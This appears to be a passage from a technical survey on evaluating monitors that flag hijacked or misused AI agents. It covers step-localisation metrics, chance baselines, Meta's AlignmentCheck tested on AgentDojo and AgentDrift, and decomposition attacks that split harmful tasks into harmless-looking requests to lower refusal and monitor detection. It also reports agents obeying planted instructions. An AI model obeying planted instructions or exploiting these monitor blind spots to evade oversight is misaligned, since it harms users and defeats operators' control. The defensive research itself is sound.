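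The tolerance should fit the use. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in a failed run, has two windows for counting an answer as correct. For automated intervention, the window runs from three steps before the labelled error up to the error itself, since a later answer may come too late. For a person debugging afterwards, it extends up to five steps on either side. The method's accuracy is 50.2% with the narrow window and 72.8% with the wide one. With step 6 as the label, the narrow window would accept {5} and {6} and reject {7, 8, 9}. The wide window would accept eleven of the twelve steps.

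*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) measures the distance from the predicted step to the nearest of several labelled steps, and calls the result "alignment" instead of accuracy. The reasoning is that human labels mark a region worth reading, and a prediction outside it may still point to a useful symptom. This measure suits debugging, where the reader wants a lead, better than undoing an attack, where the operator needs to know exactly which actions to reverse.

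In systems where several agents work together, another way to relax the target is to ask only for the responsible agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on one set of failed runs, GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. These runs had 5.7 agents on average, so there were far fewer agents than steps to choose from.

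For years, researchers who look for anomalies in time series used "point adjustment", which credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it. Lyu (2026) recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?* that this lenient rule gave near-perfect F1 to random scores. In the invoice transcript, a single flag at step 8 would earn full credit for steps 6 to 8.

### When the detector ranks steps

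When a monitor scores every step, reducing those scores to flags loses information. Suppose a monitor gives the invoice transcript the scores below, and 0.10 to each of the seven steps not listed.

| Step | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Harmful | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The top-1 hit rate is the share of transcripts whose highest-scoring step is a right answer. Step 5 scores highest here, so this transcript is a miss. The top-$k$ hit rate counts a transcript as a hit if any of its $k$ highest-scoring steps is a right answer. This transcript is a hit at $k = 2$, because step 8 ranks second. If only the first unsafe step counts as a right answer, the transcript is a miss until $k = 5$.

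Reciprocal rank gives partial credit equal to one divided by the rank of the right step. Step 6 is ranked fifth, so its reciprocal rank is 1/5. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives no credit below third place, because a maintainer wants a short list. StepFinder is a small model that scores each step of a failed multi-agent run. Its results show that the choice of $k$ can change which settings look best. On hand-crafted runs, the settings tuned for $k = 1$ put the right step first in 23.0% of cases and in the top three in 29.9%. With the settings tuned for $k = 3$, these figures were 16.7% and 35.1%.

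Step AUROC compares pairs of steps, one harmful and one harmless, instead of pairs of transcripts. The invoice transcript has $3 \times 9 = 27$ such pairs. Steps 7 and 8 each outscore eight of the nine harmless steps and step 6 outscores seven, so the AUROC is 23/27, or 0.85.

Average precision looks harder at the top of the ranking. Going down the list, it takes the precision at each harmful step and averages the results. The harmful steps rank second, third and fifth, so

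$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{5}\right) = 0.59.$$

This ranking scores well on AUROC but only moderately on average precision, mainly because a harmless step comes first. An example in *Multiple Instance Verification* (Xu, Frank and Holmes, 2023) shows the difference between the two measures more clearly. The paper's models judge whether a group of handwriting samples includes one by a given writer, and the test checks whether they also rank that writer's samples highest. For a group of five samples, two of them by the writer, two models both classified the group correctly and had an AUROC of 0.667. The model that ranked one of the writer's samples first had an average precision of 0.75, while the other had 0.58.

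### Why pooling steps across transcripts misleads

A single step-level AUROC for a whole benchmark can measure detection even when the reader thinks it measures localisation. For example, suppose a benchmark has ten transcripts of ten steps each, and one transcript is harmful. In that transcript, a monitor gives 0.6 to the only harmful step and 0.7 to the other nine. It gives 0.1 to every step in the nine harmless transcripts.

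If we pool all hundred steps, the harmful step outscores 90 of the 99 harmless ones, for an AUROC of 0.91. But it has the lowest score in its own transcript, so the AUROC there is 0. The pooled AUROC is high because the monitor scored the steps in this transcript above those in the others.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the harmful step scores 0.3, its neighbours score 0.1, and every step in the harmless transcripts scores 0.5. The AUROC within the harmful transcript is 1, while the pooled AUROC is 0.09. This monitor would show a reviewer where to look in the harmful transcript, but something else would have to find that transcript first.

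Research on surveillance video has met the same problem. Models there often train on labels for whole videos and must then find the anomalous frames. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, kept the scores of published models fixed and compared the usual pooled figure with an average taken video by video. In terms of transcripts, their second measure is

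$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \text{AUROC}_v,$$

where $V$ contains every transcript with at least one harmful and one harmless step. Models with similar pooled scores differed widely on the within-video measure, and some swapped places.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev also scored only the normal footage and found that every model separated videos by properties such as resolution and colour encoding. A model can get a high pooled score this way if anomalies are more common in some kinds of recording. An agent monitor could do something similar, such as giving high scores to every step of any run that uses email.

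Leaving out the harmless transcripts helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Localizing Anomalies from Weakly-Labeled Videos* (2020) measured localisation with a separate AUC on anomalous videos. But if the frames from all those videos are pooled, the AUC still compares frames from different videos and gives the longest videos the most weight. *Learning to Adapt to Unseen Abnormal Activities under Weak Supervision* (2022) scores each anomalous video separately and then averages the scores, because a few of the videos had about 100,000 frames while the average was about 4,000.

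Evaluations should report the within-transcript average alongside a detection measure. The average does not measure whether harmful transcripts score higher than harmless ones, and it is undefined for a transcript with no harmful step.

### What guessing would score

A hit rate is hard to interpret without the rate that random guessing would achieve. Transcripts in HINTBench average 24 steps. If a transcript of that length has one harmful step, with at least three steps before and after it, a window of three steps on each side covers seven steps. A random guess lands in that window 7/24, or 29%, of the time and matches the harmful step exactly 4% of the time.

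A random guess is more likely to land near a harmful step when a transcript has more harmful steps or is shorter. In a 24-step transcript, two harmful steps whose windows don't overlap cover 14 steps, so a single random guess lands in one of the windows 58% of the time. The invoice transcript has only twelve steps, so the seven-step window around step 6 is enough to give the same 58% rate.

For this reason, the chance rate should come from the individual transcript lengths, not their average. If half of the transcripts have 12 steps and half have 36, the average is 24, but a random guess lands near a single interior target 39% of the time, not the 29% calculated from the average.

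A simple correction puts guessing at 0 and perfection at 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{hit rate} - \text{chance rate}}{1 - \text{chance rate}}.$$

Corrected for chance, a 45% hit rate on 24-step transcripts becomes 0.22 if it counts hits within three steps and 0.43 if it counts only exact matches. *FALAT* (2026) traces failures back through the dependencies between steps. Its accuracy on hand-crafted runs was between 22.2% and 29.1% for exact matches and up to 53.4% within five steps. That eleven-step window covers almost half of a 24-step run but only about a ninth of a 100-step run, so 53.4% could be close to chance or far above it, depending on the length of the runs.

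Zhu and colleagues included a random baseline. Picking a step at random was right 15.1% of the time on automatically generated runs and 4.6% on hand-crafted ones. GPT-4o, given the whole log at once, did worse, at 11.9% and 2.9%. StepFinder reached 29.6% and 23.0%.

A longer list of guesses is also more likely to include the right step by chance. If one random guess is right 15% of the time, at least one of three different guesses should be right about 45% of the time on the same runs. StepFinder had the right step in its top three in 60% of the automatically generated runs, about 15 percentage points better than guessing. The effect of chance is stronger when a transcript has several right answers. Three random picks from the invoice transcript include at least one harmful step 62% of the time.

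A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any transcript length, but its expected average precision depends on length. In the invoice transcript, with three harmful steps among twelve, it is 0.39. People often use the share of harmful steps as the baseline, which would be 0.25 here, but that is accurate only for long transcripts. The monitor's average precision of 0.59 is therefore closer to chance than the usual baseline suggests.

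Random guessing may also be too weak a baseline. If the benchmark's attackers always put their instruction in the fourth invoice, a program that always answers "step 6" would be right every time without reading the transcript. Position also helps locate the error in real data. StepFinder includes a term that favours early steps, and removing it lowered accuracy from 29.6% to 27.0% on the automatically generated runs. A good baseline would therefore learn the usual position of the error from the training transcripts and use only that to make its predictions.

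### Located among those caught, or among all

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful transcripts. A monitor raises an alert on 60 of them and names the right step in 54. Its localisation accuracy is 90% if we count only the transcripts it caught, and 54% if we count them all. The two figures differ by the monitor's recall:

$$0.54 = 0.60 \times 0.90.$$

If an alert is true, there is a 90% chance that it names the right step, which is what a reviewer handling the alert wants to know. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the monitor needs the 54%, because in the other 46 cases the monitor either missed the attack or pointed the reviewer to the wrong step.

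The conditional figure can improve while the monitor gets worse. If the operator raises the threshold until the monitor catches only the 20 most obvious attacks, it might find the right step in 19 of them. Its accuracy then rises to 95% among caught transcripts but falls to 19% among all attack transcripts. When two monitors catch different attacks, comparing their conditional figures is fair only on the transcripts that both caught.

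Identifying the monitor's highest-scoring step can be useful even when it raised no alert. Suppose that step is the right one in 16 of the 40 transcripts the monitor missed. Its top-1 hit rate over all 100 transcripts is then 70%, and part of the problem is the alert threshold, not the ranking of steps.

Many tests of localisation skip detection. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, point out that Who&When, the benchmark on which Zhu and colleagues tested StepFinder, contains only failed runs. A method tested on it only has to locate an error, while a live monitor must also determine whether there is one. Even a perfect result on such a benchmark would therefore not show how many errors the monitor would report in practice.

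### How harmless transcripts should count

A harmless transcript has no step to find, so a localisation measure must either exclude such transcripts or assign them a score by convention. Pinjari and Saint-Germain define IoU as 1 when both the true and the flagged set are empty, but they average it over attacked transcripts only. If they had included harmless transcripts, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 1 on each of those, and with 2% of transcripts attacked, its mean IoU would have been 0.98.

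HINTBench's strict accuracy measure has this problem. A monitor gets a harmful transcript right only if it finds exactly the right steps and types of risk, and a safe one only if it labels the transcript safe and lists no risks. Since 136 of the 536 synthetic transcripts are safe, a program that labels everything safe would score 25%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13% in the version with five broad risk types.

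Adding up the counts from all transcripts instead makes F1 depend on how many harmless transcripts are in the test set. Suppose each of the 100 harmful transcripts has one harmful step, and the monitor flags one step in each of the 60 it catches, 54 of them correctly. It also flags one step in each of 10% of the harmless transcripts. With 100 harmless transcripts, the pooled F1 is 0.64. With 1,000, the same monitor has a pooled F1 of 0.42.

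The cleanest solution is to compute localisation over harmful transcripts and report the false-alarm rate on harmless ones separately. Readers can then work out the precision for their own mix of harmful and harmless transcripts. The harmless transcripts need checking too. Zhang and colleagues, who study failed tasks, note that a successful run may contain an error that a later agent repaired. They kept only successful runs that also passed checks on their tool calls and coherence. Without such checks, a monitor that spots a real mistake can be scored as raising a false alarm.

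### What a report of localisation accuracy needs to state

Each of the four detectors scores 100% on the invoice transcript by some measure. The one that flags {5} is within three steps of the first unsafe step, and the one that flags {6} matches it exactly. The late detector, which flags {7, 8, 9}, has a perfect F1 under HINTBench's matching rule, and the one that flags every step has perfect recall. A report therefore has to state the target, the tolerance, and how many steps the detector flagged or was allowed to flag. It also has to give the chance rate, since a random guess would fall within three steps of the first unsafe step 58% of the time.

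It should also say how it numbers the steps. A program that counts from zero numbers the sixth step 5, so the detector that flagged {5} may have found the first unsafe step after all. Even with the same starting number, one person may mark the action that caused an error and another the tool result that revealed it. *AgentAtlas* (2026), which counts from zero and labels the agent's decision, suggests that this explains part of the large gap it found between exact accuracy and accuracy within one step.

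The choice of unit also changes how much of the transcript a tolerance covers. HINTBench's prompt numbers every message, including tool results. If the invoice transcript were numbered that way, with agent and tool messages alternating, a tolerance of three messages on either side of step 6 would reach only steps 5 and 7. *AgentRx* (2026) reports accuracy within one, three and five steps, so readers can at least see how much a result depends on the tolerance.

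The report should include the 90%, the 54%, the false-alarm rate on harmless transcripts, how the averages were formed, and the number of transcripts. With 100 harmful transcripts, the 54% has a standard error of about five percentage points. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* uses two smaller test sets of 63 and 29 transcripts, where one transcript changes the score by 1.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. The paper advises against interpreting differences smaller than the usual spread between runs, which was two to five points.

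Counting steps instead of transcripts makes a test set look larger than it is. Steps 6, 7 and 8 all follow from the same planted line, so a monitor that scores one of them correctly will probably score the others correctly too. Abdulaziz and Bondarev account for this by resampling whole videos with replacement and recomputing the difference between two models on each resampled set. If the middle 95% of those differences includes zero, the test hasn't shown a difference between the models. The same procedure works with whole transcripts.

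Finally, developers should report how many versions of their detector they tried on the test set. Lyu gave random detectors several attempts at finding anomalies in time series and kept the best. With one attempt, random detectors could not easily score well on any of the newer measures. With about ten, they could on measures based on the ROC curve, where the best random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Extra attempts barely changed the scores based on precision and recall on most of the data, which is a reason to report average precision alongside AUROC.

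## AlignmentCheck: flagging a transcript when any step is flagged

AlignmentCheck is a monitor that Meta released in 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of security tools for agents. It marks each step true if the agent is pursuing a goal the user did not set and false otherwise, and it flags the transcript if any step is marked true. This is the maximum rule, with true scored as 1 and false as 0.

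### How it judges a step

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. After each action, the program fills a fixed prompt with the user's request, the agent's earlier steps (cut to a fixed length) and the latest action. A language model, called the backbone, reads the prompt and writes an observation, some reasoning and the verdict. The prompt contains six worked examples. In one, the user asks for a summary of renewable energy news and the agent opens a file of the user's private notes, so the correct verdict is "true".

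The instructions favor leniency. The backbone should answer false if a step relates only loosely to the request, if an unrelated step has no effect, such as waiting, or if there is doubt. It must judge only the latest action, using earlier ones as context, so small doubts about many steps never add up to a flag.

The monitor doesn't see tool results, because text planted there by an attacker could manipulate the monitor as well as the agent. But if the user in the invoice example had asked the agent to pay the bills, the account numbers would have come from the invoices, which AlignmentCheck doesn't see, so it couldn't have checked whether a payment went to the printing company or to an account in the attacker's line. Chennabasappa and colleagues expect the agent's reasoning to help in such cases, since agents often write down why they are doing something, for example that a website told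 them to transfer money.

In one logged run, the user asks the agent to visit two named websites and send the owners feedback. The agent fetches the first site, and AlignmentCheck doesn't flag the step. The agent then fetches a site that the request doesn't mention, and AlignmentCheck flags it. It flagged the fetch without reading the planted instruction, but a harmless agent that followed a genuine link could look much the same.

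This run comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. Meta replayed runs from ten models through AlignmentCheck, with its own Llama 4 Maverick as the backbone. The share of attacks that succeeded without a flag fell from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, because a flagged task counted as a failure. AlignmentCheck therefore flagged about 84% of the successful attacks and 10% of the successful harmless runs.

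### The independent test

Abbasi and colleagues ran the released prompt word for word on recorded runs from two benchmarks. They took 2,294 runs from AgentDojo in which the attacker achieved their goal and 392 runs without an attack. The second benchmark comes from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) and contains 12,536 short transcripts written by a language model, with a label on every step. The test set used here has 831 attacked transcripts, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues fixed their analysis plan and their predictions for the monitor before calling it.

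The researchers tested AlignmentCheck with two backbones, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. With both, they flagged a run if any step was flagged. To calculate an AUROC, they also needed a score that could rank runs. For Llama, they used the highest probability the model assigned to "true" at any step. For Claude, they counted the flagged steps, which is equivalent to summing step scores of 0 and 1.

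Suppose the probabilities of "true" in the invoice transcript are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 at steps 6, 7 and 8, and close to zero elsewhere. The first method gives the run a score of 0.95, and the second gives it 3. A harmless run with three barely positive verdicts would also score 3 under the second method, but only a little over 0.50 under the first.

| Benchmark | Backbone | AUROC | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
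|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Open | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| AgentDojo | Commercial | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift | Open | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AgentDrift | Commercial | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

These results are for the prompt alone, and LlamaFirewall as Meta deploys it might do better. Abbasi and colleagues left out PromptGuard, the LlamaFirewall classifier that scans incoming text for known attack phrases, and neither backbone they used is Meta's default. They also scanned runs after the fact and left the field for the agent's reasoning empty, which removed evidence that Meta's team thought agents would often reveal.

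Other features of the test may inflate the monitor's scores. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it against those attacks. AgentDrift's transcripts came from a Llama 3.3 70B model, so they may be familiar to the open backbone. One older agent model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, although reweighting the runs to correct for this left the open backbone's AUROC at 0.940.

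The monitor seems to use the meaning of the actions. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in AgentDrift, the open backbone's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. It also flagged only 21.2% of 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which an attack had failed, close to the 17.3% it flagged among runs with no attack. A text classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8% of the failed attacks, since the planted text is there whether or not the agent obeys it.

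### How much the ranking scores add

A monitor that gives only a yes or a no for each run also has an AUROC. If ties count as half, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}.$$

On AgentDojo, flagging a transcript when any step is flagged gives an AUROC of 0.864 with the open backbone and 0.923 with the commercial one. Using the maximum probability instead of the flag raises the open backbone's AUROC by about 0.07, to 0.930. Counting flagged steps raises the commercial backbone's by only 0.01, so later flags in a run added very little information to the first. On AgentDrift, each method adds about 0.04. Because the backbone and the pooling method changed together, these figures can't show which method is better.

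In AgentDojo, run length alone separates hijacked from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.675, so a count of flagged steps can partly reflect run length. Abbasi and colleagues also dropped runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 236 harmless runs. If the open backbone had flagged none of those, its false-positive rate would have been about 11% instead of 17.3%. Its precision would still be below 0.15 at a 2% attack rate.

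### Why most alerts are false

In the AgentDojo test set, 85% of the runs are hijacked, and about 97% of the open backbone's alerts are true. At a 2% attack rate, the same recall and false-positive rate give

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.900}{0.02 \times 0.900 + 0.98 \times 0.173} = 0.096.$$

Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch 18 of the 20 hijacked ones and also flag about 170 harmless ones. With the commercial backbone, it would still catch about 18 but flag only about 37 harmless ones. The precision with that backbone is 0.322 when calculated from the table's rounded rates, and Abbasi and colleagues' unrounded figure is 0.320.

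It helps to write the formula in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Before any alert, the odds that a run is hijacked are 1 to 49. An alert from the open backbone multiplies those odds by 0.900/0.173, or 5.2, and one from the commercial backbone multiplies them by 23. For an alert to be as likely true as false, the factor would have to be 49. A monitor with 90% recall would reach that factor only if it flagged no more than 1.8% of harmless runs.

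An AUROC of 0.930 can still mean many false alarms when few runs are hijacked. On average, a hijacked run outranks 93% of harmless runs, so about 7% of harmless runs rank above it. With 980 harmless runs and 20 hijacked ones, about 69 harmless runs rank above the average hijacked run. AUROC also doesn't depend on the alert threshold. The two backbones have almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo, yet one has more than three times the precision of the other.

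The precision of 0.320 is quite uncertain because it rests on about 15 flagged runs out of 392 harmless ones. Its 95% interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Some of those flags came from refusals, because the released software counts an unreadable answer as a flag. The commercial model refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo runs. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate falls from 3.8% to 2.8%, which would put the precision near 0.39 if recall stayed the same.

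Abbasi and colleagues predicted that the whole interval would lie below 0.5 on both benchmarks. It did for the open backbone but not for the commercial one on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, however, the commercial backbone flagged nearly a third of the harmless transcripts and had lower precision than the open one. An operator couldn't have chosen the better backbone from one benchmark alone.

Meta's own results also imply low precision. The 84% and 10% from its AgentDojo replay imply a precision of about 0.15 at a 2% attack rate. On 600 scenarios that Meta built, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless runs, which implies a precision of about 0.40 at the same attack rate.

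Two per cent is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate for most deployments. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8%, a figure taken from the share of user queries that are malicious. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 0.70 at that rate. On AgentDojo, the commercial backbone would have a precision of 0.67 at 8%, just below the threshold, and the open one would have 0.31.

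Requiring two flagged steps instead of one would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss attacks with only one step that serves the attacker, unless it also flagged a harmless step. At least 2,125 of AgentDrift's 5,536 attacked transcripts have exactly one such step. Under the any-step rule, false alarms increase with transcript length, as they did in Raghav's runs. AgentDrift's transcripts average fewer than six steps, so longer transcripts could produce many more false alarms.

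### How hard negatives change precision

Pinjari and Saint-Germain built 1,500 hard negatives to catch monitors that react to suspicious wording. In one, the user asks the agent to send two colleagues a summary of an email thread. The thread includes a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 transfer to a vendor. But the audit address belongs to the user's company, and every action follows the user's request.

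This wording can mislead a language model. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that wrote the transcripts review them as well, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because they contained "suspicious content". A manual check found that the model was wrong. AlignmentCheck may be harder to mislead because it doesn't read tool results, where much of this wording appears. With the open backbone, it flagged 22.1% of the harmless transcripts. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless transcripts, so it must have left some hard negatives unflagged.

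The first section described how hard negatives affected Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression: at a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 with only ordinary harmless transcripts and 0.039 with only hard negatives. For mixtures of the two, if $q$ is the share of hard negatives among the harmless transcripts, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = (1 - q) \times 0.118 + q \times 0.387,$$

while recall stays the same. If hard negatives make up just a tenth of the harmless transcripts, precision already falls to 0.098. Going from none to all has the same effect on precision as cutting the attack rate from 2% to 0.6%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the paper also says what the harmless transcripts were like.

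A small neural network that used the order of the tool calls did better, with a precision of 0.238, but it too flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary transcripts. The two trained detectors that used the text of the arguments and tool results flagged almost no harmless transcripts. A classifier based on word frequencies flagged none of the 825, and a detector that converts the text of each step into a list of numbers flagged 0.1%. But both could have learned how the transcripts were written instead of what the agent did, because about three quarters of the hard negatives mention a $5,000 amount and each category has its own stock phrases. Neither did better than chance on AgentDojo, as the section on DriftNet discusses.

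Experience at Uber suggests that real hard negatives are more varied. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe Uber's monitor, which runs a lightweight check on every session and sends doubtful ones to a stronger model. On their benchmark, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. In production, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false, and many of these came from complicated but harmless sessions, such as work on large codebases. Another 17% were real but not malicious, mostly tests by Uber's own security staff.

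A perfect record on 260 tasks does not rule out a false-alert rate of 1%. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless sessions would pass such a test about 7% of the time, and it would raise about 100 false alerts a day on the 10,000 daily sessions that Uber's system handles.

### Whether the flagged step is the right one

AlignmentCheck flags individual steps, but Abbasi and colleagues scored only whole runs. Under the any-step rule, an alert on a hijacked run counts as correct even if the flagged step was harmless. With the open backbone, about one in six hijacked AgentDojo runs contains such a false flag, if false flags are as common in hijacked runs as in harmless ones.

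This would hardly change the detection figures. If stray flags occurred independently of the attack, the monitor would have caught 88% of the hijacked runs on evidence of the attack, compared with the 90% it flagged. It matters more to a reviewer who starts at the first flag, or an operator who stops the agent there, because a stray flag may come before the attack. Checking how often this happens in AgentDrift would take no new model calls, because the benchmark labels every step and Abbasi and colleagues have published every verdict.

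## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests that look harmless and gives them to an agent one at a time. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) found that agents refuse harmful tasks far less often when they are split this way. It reports that GPT-4o, for example, refused 50% of the tasks when given them whole and 10% when given them in pieces.

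A monitor that scores each step separately has the same weakness as the agent. It can't detect what the requests achieve together, which distinguishes a harmful task from honest use. Many honest users make the same individual requests, so a monitor strict enough to flag those requests would flag honest users too.

### Evidence that adds up and evidence that doesn't

Sometimes each step is slightly suspicious. Suppose one kind of step is twice as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, and 2% of runs are harmful. Seeing one such step raises the probability of harm from 2% to about 4%. Seeing six multiplies the odds by $2^6 = 64$, from 1:49 to 64:49, which is a probability of 57%. This assumes the steps are independent within each kind of run. Transcript B had this kind of evidence, which the maximum rule did not count.

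In other cases, no step carries any evidence by itself. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call a message contextually harmful if, to a monitor,

$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad P(h \mid \tau_{t-1}, m_t) \to 1,$$

where $h$ is a harmful intent, $m_t$ is the message and $\tau_{t-1}$ is everything before it. This definition covers both situations. The earlier messages may already have raised suspicion, or they may look completely innocent until $m_t$ arrives. Adding up isolated scores can help in the first situation but not in the second.

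### A read and a send

Suppose an agent can read a confidential file or send a file to someone outside the company. A monitor that sees one step at a time gives each action a risk score of 0.2. Reading two confidential files is harmless in this example, and so is sending two public files. But reading a confidential file and then sending it out is harmful.

| Run | Harmful | Isolated scores | Average representation | Scores with history |
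|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, read | No | 0.2, 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Send, send | No | 0.2, 0.2 | (0, 1) | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Read, send | Yes | 0.2, 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Send, read | No | 0.2, 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2, 0.2 |

A pooling rule that uses only the isolated scores gets the same pair for each run, so it must give each run the same transcript score. The maximum and mean are both 0.2, the sum is 0.4, and noisy-or gives 0.36. A more complicated rule, or one fitted to data, can't distinguish the runs either, because the difference between them was lost when the steps were scored.

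The problem doesn't depend on the two actions having equal scores. Suppose a read scores $r$ and a send scores a higher value $s$. If a rule $f$ never lowers the transcript score when a step score rises, then

$$f(r, r) \le f(r, s) \le f(s, s).$$

The harmful run therefore never scores higher than both of the first two harmless runs, and any threshold that flags it also flags the run with two sends. A rule without this property could flag runs with one low score next to one higher score, but it would then be using the scores to label types of action, not to measure risk.

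A classifier that averages step representations before scoring them can fail too. Represent a read as $x_R = (1, 0)$ and a send as $x_S = (0, 1)$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives the harmful run

$$w \cdot \frac{x_R + x_S}{2} + b = \frac{(w \cdot x_R + b) + (w \cdot x_S + b)}{2},$$

which is the average of its scores for two reads and two sends. If both of those are below the threshold, so is the harmful run. Longer lists of numbers don't help, as long as the representation of each step ignores the other steps. Giving the two steps unequal weights doesn't help either, because the result still lies between the two harmless scores.

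A nonlinear classifier can separate these three runs. Multiplying the two entries of the average gives 0 for two reads or two sends, and 0.25 for the harmful run. But the product is also 0.25 for the last run in the table, where the agent sends a public file before it reads the confidential one. Averaging discards the order of the steps, so a model must process the steps in sequence to classify all four runs correctly.

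The simplest solution is to give the step scorer the history. It can then score a send at 0.9 if the agent has already read a confidential file, and the maximum rule works again. The scorer needs very little memory for this. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a two-state monitor for the policy that a program must not send anything after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, moves to a "file read" state at the first read, and stops the program if it then attempts a send.

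*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves the general point with a single logical rule in which $p_1$ and $p_2$ together imply a forbidden outcome, so each can be safe alone while the pair is unsafe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) concludes that checking the parts of an agent system separately does not guarantee that the whole is safe. These proofs show that safe parts can combine to cause harm, but not how often this happens.

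### How well monitors detect split tasks

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested how well language models could judge from subtasks whether a user's intention was malicious, using 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including disinformation, fraud and harassment. The models reached up to 86% accuracy, but they did significantly worse than when judging the harmful instruction stated outright. Accuracy fell drastically when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. Prompt engineering and combining several monitors didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't necessarily better monitors.

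If 2% of runs are harmful, a monitor that is right 86% of the time on both harmful and harmless runs has a precision of only 0.11.

A later, fuller version by Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced a dataset called DecomposedHarm and reported results more favourable to prompting. According to Pramod and colleagues, it found that a small model could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if its prompt included worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

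Pramod and colleagues built their own benchmark partly from DecomposedHarm, which contains only the users' requests. They had an open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, write the agent's replies and simulate the tool results. For the injection runs, they took the beginnings of recorded AgentDojo runs and had Gemma continue them.

| Split | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 582 | 583 | Harmful tasks in 3 to 13 requests, and ordinary multi-step tasks |
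| Hard | 582 | Same as main | Harmful tasks with unrelated requests mixed in |
| Refusal | None | 1,644 | Copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses partway |
| Injection | 1,881 | 947 | Runs in which the agent obeys or resists a planted instruction |

They compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompted language models, and three were based on guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content. Each monitor scored a run message by message, and the highest score became the transcript score. The table gives results for four of the prompted monitors, with Gemma also used as the monitor. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs.

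| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUROC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | AUROC, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The action in it | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.921 |
| Everything so far | The intention behind the tasks | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.521 |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| Quotes picked from everything so far | How suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.990 |

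Monitors detect split tasks better when they see the history. The monitor that uses the history to rate intentions missed about 4% of harmful runs, while the one that reads a single message missed 22%. Seeing the history raised the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.089 on all nine models that ran both monitors.

But scoring single messages gave an AUROC of 0.904, far above the 0.5 that isolated scores would give in the read-and-send example. Most of these transcripts must therefore contain some message that looks bad by itself. A language model also labeled the first harmful action in each run and found one in all but 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs. So even if the user's requests look harmless, carrying them out usually involves at least one action that looks harmful.

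Pramod and colleagues' method of generating the runs may also have made single messages more revealing. Gemma was given the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so the replies could have hinted at that goal. The researchers regenerated 50 runs without giving Gemma the goal, and the AUROC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. However, they ran this check with the monitor that reads the whole history, and most of its first flags were on the user's messages, which hadn't changed. The check is therefore weak evidence about the monitor that reads one agent message at a time.

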